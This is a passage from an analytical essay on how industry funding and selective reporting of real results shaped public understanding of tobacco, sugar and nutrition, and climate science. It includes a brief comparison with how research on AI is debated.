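The D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc.* (2009), summarises Kessler's findings. She found that the companies had falsely denied that smoking and secondhand smoke cause disease, that nicotine is addictive, that they controlled nicotine levels to keep people smoking, and that they marketed to the young. They had also misrepresented "light" cigarettes as less harmful and suppressed research. But she held that the government had not proved its charge that the companies deliberately held back safer designs. The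 appeal judges upheld the case against the manufacturers but dismissed from it the Council and the Tobacco Institute, both of which had already been dissolved.

The fraud involved the Council's "special projects", which ran from 1966 to 1990 and were separate from its ordinary grants. The companies used them to get favourable results and expert witnesses for lawsuits and public statements. *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, the Department of Justice's later brief to the Supreme Court, cites Kessler's findings that company lawyers directed this research and that the companies quoted the scientists as disinterested without revealing who had paid them. Later, the companies set up a Center for Indoor Air Research to study secondhand smoke, and its influential papers did not disclose their connection to the companies.

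The ordinary grants worked mostly by selection. The companies funded honest scientists because their topics were useful, or at least harmless, to the companies. The hidden funding was deceptive, and so were the companies' denials, since their own documents showed that they knew the denials were false. The appeal judges wrote that they were "not dealing with accidental falsehoods, or sincere attempts to persuade".

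The same claim about smoking could be sincere from one speaker and fraudulent from another. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, found that evidence that smoking causes lung cancer was growing between 1953 and 1964, but that scientists did not reach a consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. An independent scientist who called the question open in 1958 may well have believed it, but a cigarette executive who said so that year was contradicting what his own company acknowledged in private.

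The appeal judges held that a half-truth or a misleading omission can be fraud, even without an outright lie, if the speaker intends to create a false belief. According to the government's brief, they doubted whether a court could establish a company's intent to deceive by adding together what different employees knew, if no single person knew all the facts. They didn't have to settle the question, because senior executives had known the facts and approved statements that contradicted them.

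### A propagandist who shares only real results

Oreskes and Conway argue that the industry's campaign delayed action on smoking. This is hard to prove from history alone, because doctors and legislators smoked too, and the companies gave politicians a lot of money. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, the philosophers James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner built a model to test whether such a campaign could work by itself.

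The scientists work much like those in Holman and Bruner's model, except that they all use the same sound method. They know that the old treatment succeeds half the time, but at first they can't tell whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. It is slightly better. In each round, those who lean towards the new treatment test it on a fixed number of patients, and the scientists usually end up nearly certain that it is better.

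The policymakers run no tests. They start out sceptical of the new treatment, and each hears from some of the scientists. They also hear from a propagandist, who can see every result and passes on only those in which the new treatment happened to do worse than the old one. The propagandist doesn't make up results or influence the scientists. Even so, in many of the simulations the scientists correctly concluded that the new treatment was better, while the policymakers became almost certain that it wasn't.

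This is possible because small studies often go wrong by chance. Suppose a new treatment really succeeds 60% of the time. The chance that fewer than half the patients recover is about 17% in a study of ten patients and about 2% in a study of 100. If scientists test 1,000 patients in groups of ten, they will produce about 17 misleading studies, but with groups of 100 there is only about a one in six chance that they will produce any.

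In this model, if 100 honest scientists each run one study of ten patients, a policymaker has to hear directly from 24 of them to outweigh the propagandist. A success counts for the new treatment exactly as much as a failure counts against it, so the policymaker's belief depends on the number of successes minus the number of failures. An average study has six successes and four failures, a balance of +2. The propagandist can pass on about 17 misleading studies, which average about 3.6 successes and 6.4 failures, a balance of −2.8. Those 17 studies add up to about −47, so it takes 24 average studies to outweigh them.

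The same calculation for other cases, with 100 scientists each time, gives these figures:

| True success rate | Patients per study | Share of studies that mislead | Scientists a policymaker must hear from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 | 26% | 80 |
| 60% | 10 | 17% | 24 |
| 70% | 10 | 5% | 3 |
| 60% | 100 | 2% | 1 |

In the simulations, too, policymakers were easiest to mislead when studies were small and the difference between the treatments was slight. Adding scientists often made policymakers easier to mislead. With 200 scientists instead of 100, the propagandist had twice as many misleading studies to share, and a policymaker who still had time for only 24 scientists now drifted towards the wrong answer. A long scientific debate could have a similar effect, because it gave the propagandist more rounds in which to share misleading studies.

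Some of the effect comes from double counting, since policymakers may hear about the same misleading study from both its author and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist became weaker but could still mislead people. In the 60% example, the number of scientists needed falls from 24 to about 19.

They also modelled a propagandist who runs experiments and publishes only the favourable ones. This propagandist did best by making each study as small as possible. In the extreme case, the propagandist runs 1,000 one-patient studies and reports only the 400 in which the treatment failed. Adding independent scientists always helped counter this tactic. But running experiments costs money, and people may dismiss the results once they learn who paid. When a field is large and its studies are small, it is cheaper and safer for the propagandist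 to share favourable results that other people have already found.

In another version, a journalist with no agenda replaced the propagandist and reported one result for each side in every round. Policymakers still moved towards the truth, but balanced reporting never improved their beliefs compared with reporting results at random, and it often made their progress much slower. The Fairness Doctrine held American broadcasters to a similar rule from 1949 to 1987, and Oreskes and Conway say the tobacco industry used it to demand airtime.

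People also share research selectively without industry backing. Tech Policy Press' *Addressing the Dangers of Misrepresenting Scientific Evidence Online* describes a study of 5 million tweets about face masks. People on both sides promoted some studies and disparaged others, until each side had its own body of scientific evidence.

### How well the model fits tobacco

The policymakers in the model are rather naive, because they never ask why one source always reports bad news about the new treatment. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that real policymakers could discount such a source, but warn that some sensible-looking rules for doing this lead to lasting polarisation. They accept that a model can't establish what happened in the tobacco case, but think it strengthens the historians' argument by showing that the method could have worked.

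The model arguably fits cigarettes less well than the paper suggests. Smokers get lung cancer at ten or more times the rate of people who have never smoked, and some of the important early studies followed tens of thousands of people. With an effect that large, chance would have produced few contrary studies for the companies to share. They did promote favorable research, and in 1954 the Committee sent a pamphlet of such research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. But pointing to other causes of lung cancer and denying the evidence probably helped the companies more.

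Secondhand smoke is a better match because it raises a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by roughly a quarter, an increase small enough that many honest scientists could fail to detect it.

### What the comparison can show about AI

Critics of the AI industry often bring up tobacco. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, for example, compare technology companies' grants to universities with those of cigarette companies. Part of the comparison applies to any subject, because true findings can mislead when someone has picked them for their conclusion, whether that person works for an AI company, a safety charity or an opponent of regulation.

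The comparison is much weaker for claims about the future. Historians can call some tobacco research a distraction because they know what cigarettes did to smokers. The true success rate in the model is also known, because the modelers set it. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about whether advanced AI will kill everyone. An investigator can still show that a campaigner shares only the studies that suit one side, by comparing them with all the published research. But that comparison won't show whether the audience ended up closer to the truth.

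Deception about a forecast is also harder to prove. Kessler could rely on documents in which the companies acknowledged facts they denied in public. A leaked memo might show that the head of an AI company privately puts the risk of catastrophe much higher or lower than in interviews. That would be good evidence of insincerity, but the private estimate could be wrong too.

For the same reason, "we need more research" means something different in the AI debate. Cigarette companies said it about a question their own scientists had largely answered, but a person who says it about extinction from AI may be right. Some people who hold the present-harms framing suspect that talk of extinction serves AI companies the way heredity served tobacco companies. To prove this, they would need evidence that AI companies promote the subject to distract from harms the companies already know about.

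Tobacco is a closer parallel for claims about what AI systems do now. A company can hold unpublished results about bias or dangerous behaviour in its products, just as cigarette companies held unpublished results about nicotine. As with small studies of smoking, researchers can run thousands of short tests on an AI model, and some will make it look alarming and others harmless. Campaigners on either side can find plenty of real results to share, and readers who see only those won't know how many tests came out the other way.

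## Nutrition: the sugar industry and a dispute over what its money changed

In the 1960s, most American experts blamed heart disease mainly on saturated fat, the kind in butter and beef, while a smaller group around the British nutritionist John Yudkin mainly blamed sugar. In 1967 the Harvard nutritionists Robert McGandy, Mark Hegsted and Fredrick Stare published a two-part review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that played down the evidence against sugar. They did not tell readers that the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade group, had paid for it.

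Historians disagree about whether the sugar industry's money changed anything. They have no evidence as decisive as the trial that showed two heart-rhythm drugs killed people, or the court finding that the tobacco companies had committed fraud.

### What the documents show

Cristin Kearns, a dentist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), discovered the industry's letters. In 2016 Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz published an analysis of them in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. According to UCSF's *Sugar papers reveal industry role shifting national heart disease focus* (2016), they studied more than 340 documents exchanged between the industry and two scientists on its advisory boards, Hegsted and the chemist Roger Adams.

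Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research* gives the order of events. In 1964 John Hickson, an executive at the foundation, proposed that it pay for research to "refute our detractors". He recruited Stare, who chaired Harvard's nutrition department, to the foundation's advisory board. In July 1965, just after a medical journal ran articles linking sugar to heart disease, Hickson agreed to pay Hegsted and McGandy $6,500 (about $48,000 in 2016 dollars) to review the papers that found "some special metabolic peril in sucrose". The foundation set the review's objective, contributed articles for it and received drafts.

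Kearns and her co-authors concluded that the reviewers had applied a double standard to the evidence against sugar. In a blog post, *Sugar industry funding of research, 1967 style*, the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2016) called the episode "shocking manipulation". She was more careful about motive in her commentary for the journal that published the Kearns paper. In that commentary, quoted by the bioethics site BioEdge, she thought the investigators knew what the funder expected and produced it, perhaps deliberately, perhaps unconsciously, or perhaps "because they genuinely believed saturated fat to be the greater threat".

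### The objection and the reply

The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer argued in *Science* in February 2018 that there was no "sugar conspiracy", or at least none that they could identify. Their case, as Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Researchers Challenge Claims That Sugar Industry Shifted Blame to Fat* summarises it, depends heavily on the order of events. Hegsted's group had just finished a study in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The dairy industry had paid for the study and was dismayed by the result. The sugar industry heard of the findings only afterwards, and then offered money for a review.

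They also argued that such arrangements were ordinary. Food companies funded scientists on both sides of the debate, and journals did not yet require authors to disclose this funding. At the time, the theory that fat causes heart disease had much more evidence and expert support than the theory that sugar does. The American Heart Association had already told Americans to eat less saturated fat, so the 1967 review can't have caused that advice.

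Three months later *Science* printed a reply by Kearns, Schmidt, Apollonio and Glantz, *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (2018). They said that Hegsted's willingness to upset the dairy industry had no bearing on whether his review treated sugar fairly. They also denied having concluded that the review "meaningfully shaped the course of dietary science and policy". They said their claim was that this sponsorship, together with other evidence, suggested the industry may have a long history of influence.

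That is a much weaker claim than the one most people had heard. Johns and Oppenheimer, whose response appeared alongside the letter, quoted press interviews in which the UCSF team said the review had helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". UCSF's announcement quotes Kearns saying the review "helped shape" both public opinion and scientists' views. The historians are right that researchers are responsible for what they tell reporters. But an unfair review is still unfair if its authors were sincere, and everyone taking industry money doesn't show that the money was harmless, since a field in which everyone takes it could be more biased than one in which a few people do.

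### Why a sincere reviewer can still fit industrial selection

Hegsted had blamed fat when the dairy industry was paying him, so he probably didn't need sugar money to blame it again. This is good evidence against a charge of corruption, but no evidence against industrial selection. If the foundation learned what Hegsted thought and then paid him to write more of it, it chose him because he sincerely held that view.

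The foundation also seems to have stopped funding research that produced unfavorable results. Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017) report in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* that it ended funding for animal experiments and never disclosed early results suggesting that sugar raises triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Companies similarly stopped funding Roger Winkle after he reported harm from a heart drug. Withholding results, however, goes beyond selecting which research to fund.

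The money started earlier than the dispute suggests, which is more awkward for both sides. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* (2025), a history very critical of the industry, traces its funding of Stare, and of the physiologist Ancel Keys, to 1944. Keys became the best-known advocate of the fat theory. The Harvard scientists therefore formed the views they held in 1965 in a department that had received sugar money. But the early Harvard project concerned tooth decay, and in 1944 the foundation could hardly have been choosing people for their opinions about fat and heart disease. The dates alone don't show whether long contact with the industry influenced those opinions or the foundation kept funding people whose opinions turned out to be convenient.

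To show that selection mattered, a historian would first need the foundation's full list of applicants and grants, and a baseline of what nutrition researchers believed at the time. If half of the researchers who studied diet and heart disease suspected sugar and almost none of them got grants, that would suggest selection. But grants that went mostly to researchers who blamed fat would be very weak evidence of selection if hardly anyone in the field suspected sugar.

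For the money to have made a difference, it must also have produced something that would not have existed without it. Hegsted might have written the same review unpaid, and Johns and Oppenheimer point out that nobody has shown otherwise. Useful evidence would include grant recipients publishing more, or training more students, than similar scientists without such grants. Citations could show whether later researchers and committees relied on the 1967 review or on the larger body of earlier work.

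Finally, a historian would have to account for industry money on the other side of the dispute. Slate Star Codex's *Some Context For That NYT Sugar Article* (2016) points to a well-known analysis, supported by the National Dairy Council, that found no link between saturated fat and heart disease. Another paper, which found that replacing fat with sugar doesn't help and may do harm, had authors affiliated with the dairy and beef industries.

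Opposing funders may cancel each other out, but only on the question they disagree about. Suppose 40 of 100 researchers blame fat, 40 blame sugar and 20 blame something no food company cares about, such as stress at work. Each researcher writes one paper a year. If the sugar industry triples the output of the first group and the dairy industry triples that of the second, those two groups each write 120 papers. The balance between fat and sugar is unchanged, but the share of papers about stress falls from 20% to under 8%.

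### Coca-Cola and the exercise researchers

The Global Energy Balance Network (2014–2015) is a clearer case of a company backing scientists whose emphasis it liked. In August 2015 the *New York Times* revealed that Coca-Cola had spent $1.5 million to create it. The network argued that people gain weight when they consume more energy than they burn, and that it is easier to balance the two by exercising and eating a lot than by doing little of either. This made exercise the main issue and food and drink a lesser one. The network closed within months of the *Times* report.

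*Science organisations and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community* analyses the company's own proposal, whereas critics have usually had to guess a company's intentions from the projects it funds. Coca-Cola wanted the network to "change the conversation" about obesity.

The scientists had their own reasons to study exercise. Steven Blair, a former president of the American College of Sports Medicine, had been publishing on fitness and death rates since the 1980s, and he was central to setting up the network. Serodio, McKee and Stuckler (2018) reported in *Coca-Cola – a model of transparency in research partnerships?* that he had published more Coca-Cola-funded articles than anyone else on the company's published lists of recipients. He received about $5.4 million to study energy balance in people who consume a lot of energy. Exercise is good for people, so Coca-Cola could benefit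 from honest research on it, as cigarette companies had from research on asbestos.

The company also paid for a place on conference programmes. In 2012 it gave $100,000 to the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health. *Big food and drink sponsorship of conferences and speakers* quotes an email in which Rhona Applebaum, a Coca-Cola executive, told scientists that the sponsorship "allowed us two panels". One was about sitting too much and the other about the future of physical activity research. Applebaum said the company had only suggested a topic area.

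A Coca-Cola memo denied any involvement "in the deliberations about the agenda, topic areas and speakers". *How Coca-Cola Shaped the International Congress on Physical Activity and Public Health* compares the memo with Applebaum's emails, which show that Applebaum helped choose what the company's researchers would present. So the speakers may have been sincere while the company's account of how they got their slots was misleading.

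None of this measures the effect on the public. To do that, researchers would have to check whether coverage of exercise displaced coverage of soft drinks while the network was active, or whether the exposé drew more attention to soft drinks than the network drew away from them.

### Do sponsored studies reach different conclusions?

Researchers have also compared large numbers of nutrition studies with and without industry funding. Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues collected 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk for *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (2007). Two people judged whether each conclusion was favourable without knowing who had paid, and a third classified the sponsors without seeing the conclusions.

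Only 111 of the articles named a funder. The main comparison covered 24 funded entirely by industry and 52 with no industry money. Leaving out neutral conclusions, the odds of a favourable conclusion (favourable papers divided by unfavourable ones) were 7.6 times as high in the industry group. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 46, so the true difference could be anywhere from slight to enormous. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, noted that none of the 16 experiments funded by industry alone reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with seven of the other 19.

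*Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (Chartres, Fabbri and Bero, 2016) pooled eight reports covering 340 studies of various foods and found a much weaker effect. Sponsored studies were 1.31 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.72. If 50 in 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 66 in 100 sponsored studies would, though the data are also compatible with no difference or with 86 in 100. Five of the reports the reviewers found had compared the quality of the studies' methods, and none linked lower quality to industry money.

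The newest large comparison found a huge gap. Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, examined 500 studies of meat and health:

| Ties to the meat industry | Studies | Favourable | Neutral or mixed | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 78 | 69% | 27% | 4% |
| Unclear | 99 | 23% | 24% | 53% |
| None declared | 323 | 9% | 27% | 64% |

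They write that studies with industry ties were "16 times more likely" to favour meat, but 16 is the odds ratio after adjusting for study design and quality. The raw percentages, 69% and 9%, differ by a factor of about eight.

Even eight is not directly comparable with the 1.31. If 60% of independent studies of a food are favourable, the ratio can't exceed 1.67, because sponsored studies can't be more than 100% favourable. Few independent studies favour meat, so its ratio can be much larger. The foods also differ, and a pooled average can be small even when the effect for one of them is strong.

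The meat figures don't show that anyone distorted a result. Teimouri and colleagues counted a study as favourable if it found increased nutritional value, and they did not adjust for which question each study asked. A trade association might pay for a trial of whether beef supplies enough iron, while a public agency pays for a twenty-year study of bacon and cancer. Even if both studies were correct, the table would still show a large gap.

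Lesser and colleagues listed selective funding first among their possible explanations. In their sample, every article funded only by industry was about the sponsor's own product or a competitor's. Their other possible explanations included biased study design and unpublished results. These reviews can't separate selection from pressure, because they compared papers instead of following researchers before and after their first industry grant.

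### How historians choose their cases

Historians also select what they study and how they tell it. Kearns and her co-authors studied one industry's letters to two scientists, and Glantz worked at a centre for research on tobacco control, where the story of an industry hiding its product's dangers was very familiar. Their findings appeared as public health campaigners were shifting their attention from fat to sugar and pressing for taxes on soft drinks. Johns and Oppenheimer warned that conspiracy stories can "distort the past in the service of contemporary causes".

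Papers still repeat the strong version of the sugar story despite the correction. *Diabetic Neuropathy of the Retina and Inflammation*, a 2023 paper about eye disease, says the industry may have largely influenced nearly five decades of research. *John Yudkin's hypothesis* (2024) says the Sugar Research Foundation helped shape the American Heart Association's advice, although the association was already warning about saturated fat before the Harvard review. By contrast, hardly anyone mentions that the dairy industry paid for a study that damaged it.

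Critics of the sugar story deserve the same scrutiny over industry funding, although an industry can find a paper useful without having been involved in it. In a public question session in March 2018, archived as Johns (2023) in *Science AMA Series*, a reader asked Johns about industry money. Johns said there had been none, and that a sugar industry representative had emailed after publication to ask how the two historians became interested in the subject.

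Choosing cases by how they ended can have a large effect. Suppose industry backed one side in 100 scientific disputes, and that side turned out to be wrong in 50 of them. If historians write about 40 of those 50 but only five of the others, a reader will find that industry was wrong in 89% of the known cases.

People who look for parallels to AI face the same temptation. Someone who distrusts AI companies will think of cigarettes, and someone who distrusts alarm about AI will think of an old panic that came to nothing. Both already know how their example ended. A fairer sample would be chosen by what people could see at the time, such as who was paying, how divided the experts were and how much evidence each side had. It would also include disputes in which the funded side was right. Sugar in 1967 is a good case by that standard, partly because its outcome is still unclear. The American Heart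 Association still tells people to limit saturated fat, and now added sugar as well.

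## Climate change: how news media gave a minority view more visibility than its research record

People who study news coverage of climate change have a much better baseline than historians of the sugar dispute, who don't know what share of nutrition researchers suspected sugar in 1967. McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, cite four studies from 2004 to 2014 as evidence that 97% of the relevant experts agree that humans contribute to climate change. Yet in the 1990s a reader of the leading American newspapers could easily have thought that scientists were evenly divided. Oil companies worked to create that impression, and reporters who had no wish to help them contributed to it by trying to be fair.

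### How equal treatment favours a minority

Journalists have long treated balance as part of their job. When people disagree about something important, the reporter finds a credible spokesperson for each side and gives both about the same attention. On a political question, this protects readers from the reporter's own opinions. On a scientific question, it also lets the reporter quote an opponent instead of checking a technical claim, which few reporters have the time or training to do.

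Suppose 97 of 100 scientists hold one view and three hold another, and newspapers run 100 stories that each quote one scientist from each side. Each of the three dissenters gets about 33 quotes on average, while each of the other 97 gets about one. The average dissenter is therefore quoted about 32 times as often as the average scientist in the majority, even though no editor preferred the dissenting view and no scientist changed their mind. This ratio equals the size of the majority divided by the size of the minority, so quoting both sides equally distorts coverage more as expert agreement grows.

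Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, measured how often American newspapers did this. They searched the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* from 1988 to 2002 for news stories about global warming, leaving out editorials and letters, and read a random sample of 636. They sorted the 340 that dealt with the human contribution to warming into four categories:

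| How the story treated human-caused warming | Share of stories |
|---|---|
| Presented only the case that it exists | 5.9% |
| Gave both sides but stressed that it exists | 35.3% |
| Gave both sides roughly equal attention | 52.6% |
| Gave both sides but stressed the doubts | 6.2% |

Most stories in 1988 and 1989 stressed the human contribution to climate change. Balanced coverage became the norm in 1990, as a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople became regular sources. By then, reporters cited government officials, who often relied on the sceptics' findings, more than they cited scientists. In one balanced story from 1995, the *Washington Post* reported the fears of the president of the Maldives, a country at risk from rising seas. It then quoted Piers Corbyn of a London forecasting firm, who expected the greenhouse theory to become "the biggest scientific gaffe of the century".

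The 53% figure is a little unfair to the newspapers' early coverage. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported a "discernible" human influence on the climate in its second assessment, published in 1996. A reporter who quoted both sides in 1990 departed from a weaker consensus than one who did so in 2002.

Boykoff and Boykoff also scored stories on what governments should do about warming. They found balance in 78% of these and counted it as bias too, arguing that scientists agreed on the need for immediate, compulsory measures. The Inkstain blog post *boykoff revisited* (2008) objected that this confuses scientific findings with judgments about what people ought to do. The objection seems right, because climate scientists can estimate how much carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but whether a coal tax is worth its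 cost depends partly on economics and values, and a newspaper has good reason to quote people who disagree about those. The blogger accepted that the study had found a real problem in how reporters described the science.

Inkstain's 2005 post *The Media and Climate Change* cited surveys in which most Americans already accepted that greenhouse gases were altering the climate. Balanced coverage may therefore have misled readers less than its critics feared. Boykoff and Boykoff thought such coverage had helped delay action on climate change, but they analysed articles and didn't test what readers believed or trace any government decision to the coverage.

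### Newspapers after 2005

McAllister and colleagues, including one of the Boykoffs, repeated the analysis with 17 newspapers in Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. They randomly selected 4,856 articles from 2005 to 2019, and two people coded each one. Of the 2,662 articles that took a position on the causes of climate change, 90% presented humans as the main cause. About 6% gave natural causes equal weight, and 4% denied or played down the human role.

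Accuracy fell to 82% in 2010, soon after hackers released climate scientists' emails from the University of East Anglia, and peaked at 96% in 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement. The lowest scores, between 71% and 73%, belonged to three conservative papers, Canada's *National Post*, Australia's *Daily Telegraph* and Britain's *Daily Mail*. The *Guardian* scored 95% and the *Toronto Star* 97%.

These results aren't directly comparable with those of the 2004 study. The later study includes editorials and letters, leaves out the *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal*, and counts a story as accurate if it takes human-caused warming for granted. But both studies include the *New York Times* and *Washington Post*, which published about 70% of the stories the Boykoffs sampled from. In the later study, only 7% of the *Times* articles and 4% of the *Post* articles were falsely balanced. Different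 coding rules alone are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

Many researchers don't seem to have noticed. They had cited the 2004 paper 808 times since 2016, often as evidence that false balance was still a problem.

McAllister has since told Planet: Critical that newspapers now get the science right but still give opponents of climate action too much room when they discuss solutions. Balance in coverage of solutions is harder to measure, because no one has found expert agreement on policies such as carbon taxes comparable to the 97% agreement on climate science.

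Accurate coverage can also be selective. Pielke's *climate journalism is broken* describes an analysis of 51,230 climate papers published in 2020. Only about 9% received any media coverage, and 2% received more than 20 mentions. The papers in that 2% came mainly from six journals and tended to focus on the natural sciences and health, the global scale, and the end of the century. Pielke, a long-standing critic of how the media and scientists use climate scenarios, adds that many of the most-covered papers relied on RCP8.5, a very-high-emissions scenario. A newspaper could get a perfect score in McAllister and colleagues' study while reporting mostly the more alarming part of mainstream research.

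### Comparing 386 contrarians with 386 scientists

Print newspapers are a shrinking part of the media. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists and contrarians* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) covered a much wider range of outlets, including blogs, and counted people instead of classifying articles.

The researchers first listed 386 "contrarians", their word for people who publicly oppose the consensus. They drew the names from speakers at conferences of the Heartland Institute, a think tank that opposes climate regulation, lead authors on a 2015 report written to rival the IPCC's, and people profiled by DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate disinformation. The list included politicians and business people as well as scientists. For comparison, the researchers took the 386 most-cited authors from about 200,000 research papers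 on climate change.

They then searched for all 772 names in about 100,000 English-language articles published between 2000 and October 2016. Because only 224 of the contrarians had published any research in the database, they also compared those 224 with the 224 most-cited scientists:

| What they counted | Contrarians | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Media articles, all outlets (386 in each group) | 26,072 | 17,530 |
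| Media articles, 30 mainstream outlets (386) | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| Media articles, all outlets (224) | 16,670 | 15,896 |
| Media articles, 30 mainstream outlets (224) | 1,619 | 2,235 |
| Research papers (224) | 3,367 | 12,665 |
| Citations (224) | 130,833 | 992,206 |

The full group of contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than the scientists across all outlets, but only 1% more in mainstream outlets. Most of their advantage came from non-scientists who got attention from blogs and smaller sites. Among people who had published research, the contrarians' lead across all outlets shrank to 5% (the paper reports 1%, but its counts give 5%), and mainstream outlets featured the scientists 38% more often. That advantage is still small given that the scientists had almost four times as many papers and more than seven times as many citations.

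The 49% is closer to a measure of visibility per prominent person, so it can't show that climate news contained more contrarians than scientists. Petersen and colleagues believe their list covers most of the important contrarians, but their 386 scientists are a tiny fraction of the more than 50,000 climate researchers in their data. An article that quotes any of the others adds nothing to the scientists' total. The balance norm would raise visibility per person for contrarians simply because reporters have fewer of them to call.

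Counting names also gives an article that ridicules someone the same weight as one that relies on their expertise. To check the context, the team read 2,256 articles from six outlets. Contrarians were more likely to appear as a passing mention or in a quote with no scientific content, while scientists were more likely to discuss science or write the article themselves. Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal* treated the two groups more equally.

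Petersen and colleagues overstated their findings when they said their figures demonstrated that new media were crowding out mainstream sources. They added up coverage over 16 years, so they couldn't show that mainstream coverage fell, or grew more slowly, as the newer outlets expanded.

### The dispute over the list of names

The climate scientist Judith Curry, who was on the list, called the study the worst she had seen in a reputable journal in *The latest travesty in 'consensus enforcement'* (Curry, 2019). She objected to using an activist website to classify scientists and to comparing politicians and journalists with researchers. If the list included politicians who doubted the consensus, she argued, a fair comparison would include Al Gore and Greta Thunberg. She also noticed that the list included Scott Denning, a scientist who strongly supports the IPCC's conclusions and had gone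 to a Heartland conference to defend them.

Others were more worried about how editors would use the names. The National Association of Scholars' *Nature Communications Creates a Scientist Blacklist* accused the journal of promoting censorship. That fear had some basis, since Petersen had said in the university's press release, quoted by Curry, "It's time to stop giving these people visibility". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Journalistic Balancing Act?* had earlier made a similar complaint against the Boykoffs, but the institute had an interest in the matter because the Boykoffs had named it as an industry lobby group.

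*Nature Communications* published the study on August 13, 2019. Sixteen days later it issued Petersen and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2019), which removed names from two figures and anonymized the data in a third. Petersen and colleagues' longer *Addendum* (2020), published that January, explained that 226 names came from the Heartland conferences and the rival report, and 160 from DeSmog. Eight people had qualified for both groups, some because the software confused them with scientists who shared their surname and others because they were highly cited researchers with contrarian views. The team had counted all eight as contrarians and said that moving them would not change the main findings.

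Petersen and colleagues also conceded that it would be "tautological" to show that contrarians get more publicity and scientists more citations, because contrarians get onto such lists partly by being heard in public, and the scientists were chosen because other scientists cite them. They said their contribution was to consider the two measures together. The published contrarians averaged about 15 media articles per research paper, compared with one for the top scientists. But dividing publicity by research output doesn't remove the problem, because the contrarians were still selected partly for publicity and the scientists for citations, which are closely related to research output.

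### Which press releases reach the newspapers

A better test of selection is to compare everyone who sought coverage with those who got it. Wetts, a sociologist at Brown University, did this with press releases about climate change (Wetts 2020). She took about a fifth of those that organisations distributed through PR Newswire between 1985 and 2013, and used plagiarism-detection software to find which ones the *New York Times*, *Wall Street Journal* or *USA Today* quoted or paraphrased.

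Newspapers covered about 14% of the press releases that opposed climate action in Wetts's sample of 1,768, and 7% of those that supported it, according to Courthouse News' *Opponents of Climate Action Get More News Coverage Than Supporters, Study Finds*. The *Wall Street Journal* wasn't responsible for the difference, and Columbia Journalism Review reports that it didn't shrink in later years. Large companies and business coalitions were relatively successful at getting coverage, though heavily polluting industries had no particular advantage. Scientific and technical organisations were the least successful. Wetts told Popular Science, in *Major news outlets are handing the mic to big business*, that she had expected the opposite.

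These success rates don't show which side appeared more often overall, because releases opposing action were fairly rare. If organisations had sent out 100 releases against action and 900 for it, the papers would have used 14 opposing releases and 63 supporting ones, more than four times as many.

The rates also don't show why editors chose as they did. Editors may have wanted an opponent to balance the many supporters, or thought a large company's statement was news whatever it said. Wetts could only observe the releases that organisations chose to send. A stronger test would be to send editors similar statements under different names. The low rate for scientific organisations is especially hard to interpret, since reporters can learn about research from journals and interviews without using a press release.

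Wetts's results don't necessarily conflict with the 90% accuracy that McAllister and colleagues found, because a story can describe the science correctly and also quote a manufacturer who says that a climate bill will eliminate jobs.

### Corporate money and contrarian language

For *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2016), Yale sociologist Farrell collected 40,785 texts that 164 sceptical organisations had produced between 1993 and 2013, including press releases, policy statements and blog posts. He used topic-modelling software, which identifies themes from words that tend to occur together. Some themes were more common among groups with corporate funding, according to a summary by the World Economic Forum (2015).

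Farrell wrote that the data show how funding "influences" what such groups produce. The journal's press note said it "likely influences" them, while DeSmog's *Research Confirms ExxonMobil, Koch-funded Climate Denial Echo Chamber Polluted Mainstream Media* (2015) treated the influence as certain. A later study, *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, describes the earlier work as showing a correlation, which is the safest reading. The later study's own attempt to link funding to specific claims had usable data for only 14 observations.

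Companies may have changed what these groups wrote, or they may have funded groups whose writing they already liked, which would be industrial selection. As with the nutrition studies, separating the two would require comparing each group's texts before and after its first corporate grant.

Farrell (2016) also compared the groups' texts with news articles and political texts. He represented each text as a vector, or list of numbers, and measured the similarity of two texts by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. This score is the same in either direction, so a high score can't show who influenced whom. Two texts may also be similar without any influence, for example when a newspaper and a think tank use the same words because both are writing about the same treaty.

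### Who was sincere

These datasets don't record what anyone believed. In *A Closer Look at Climate Change Skepticism*, the NASA climatologist Claire Parkinson says people assume that the oil industry has bought scientists who dissent, "but that's not always true". The article also notes that the sceptical climatologist Patrick Michaels was a visiting scientist at an institute that received oil and gas money. That tie alone doesn't show whether his views or the money came first.

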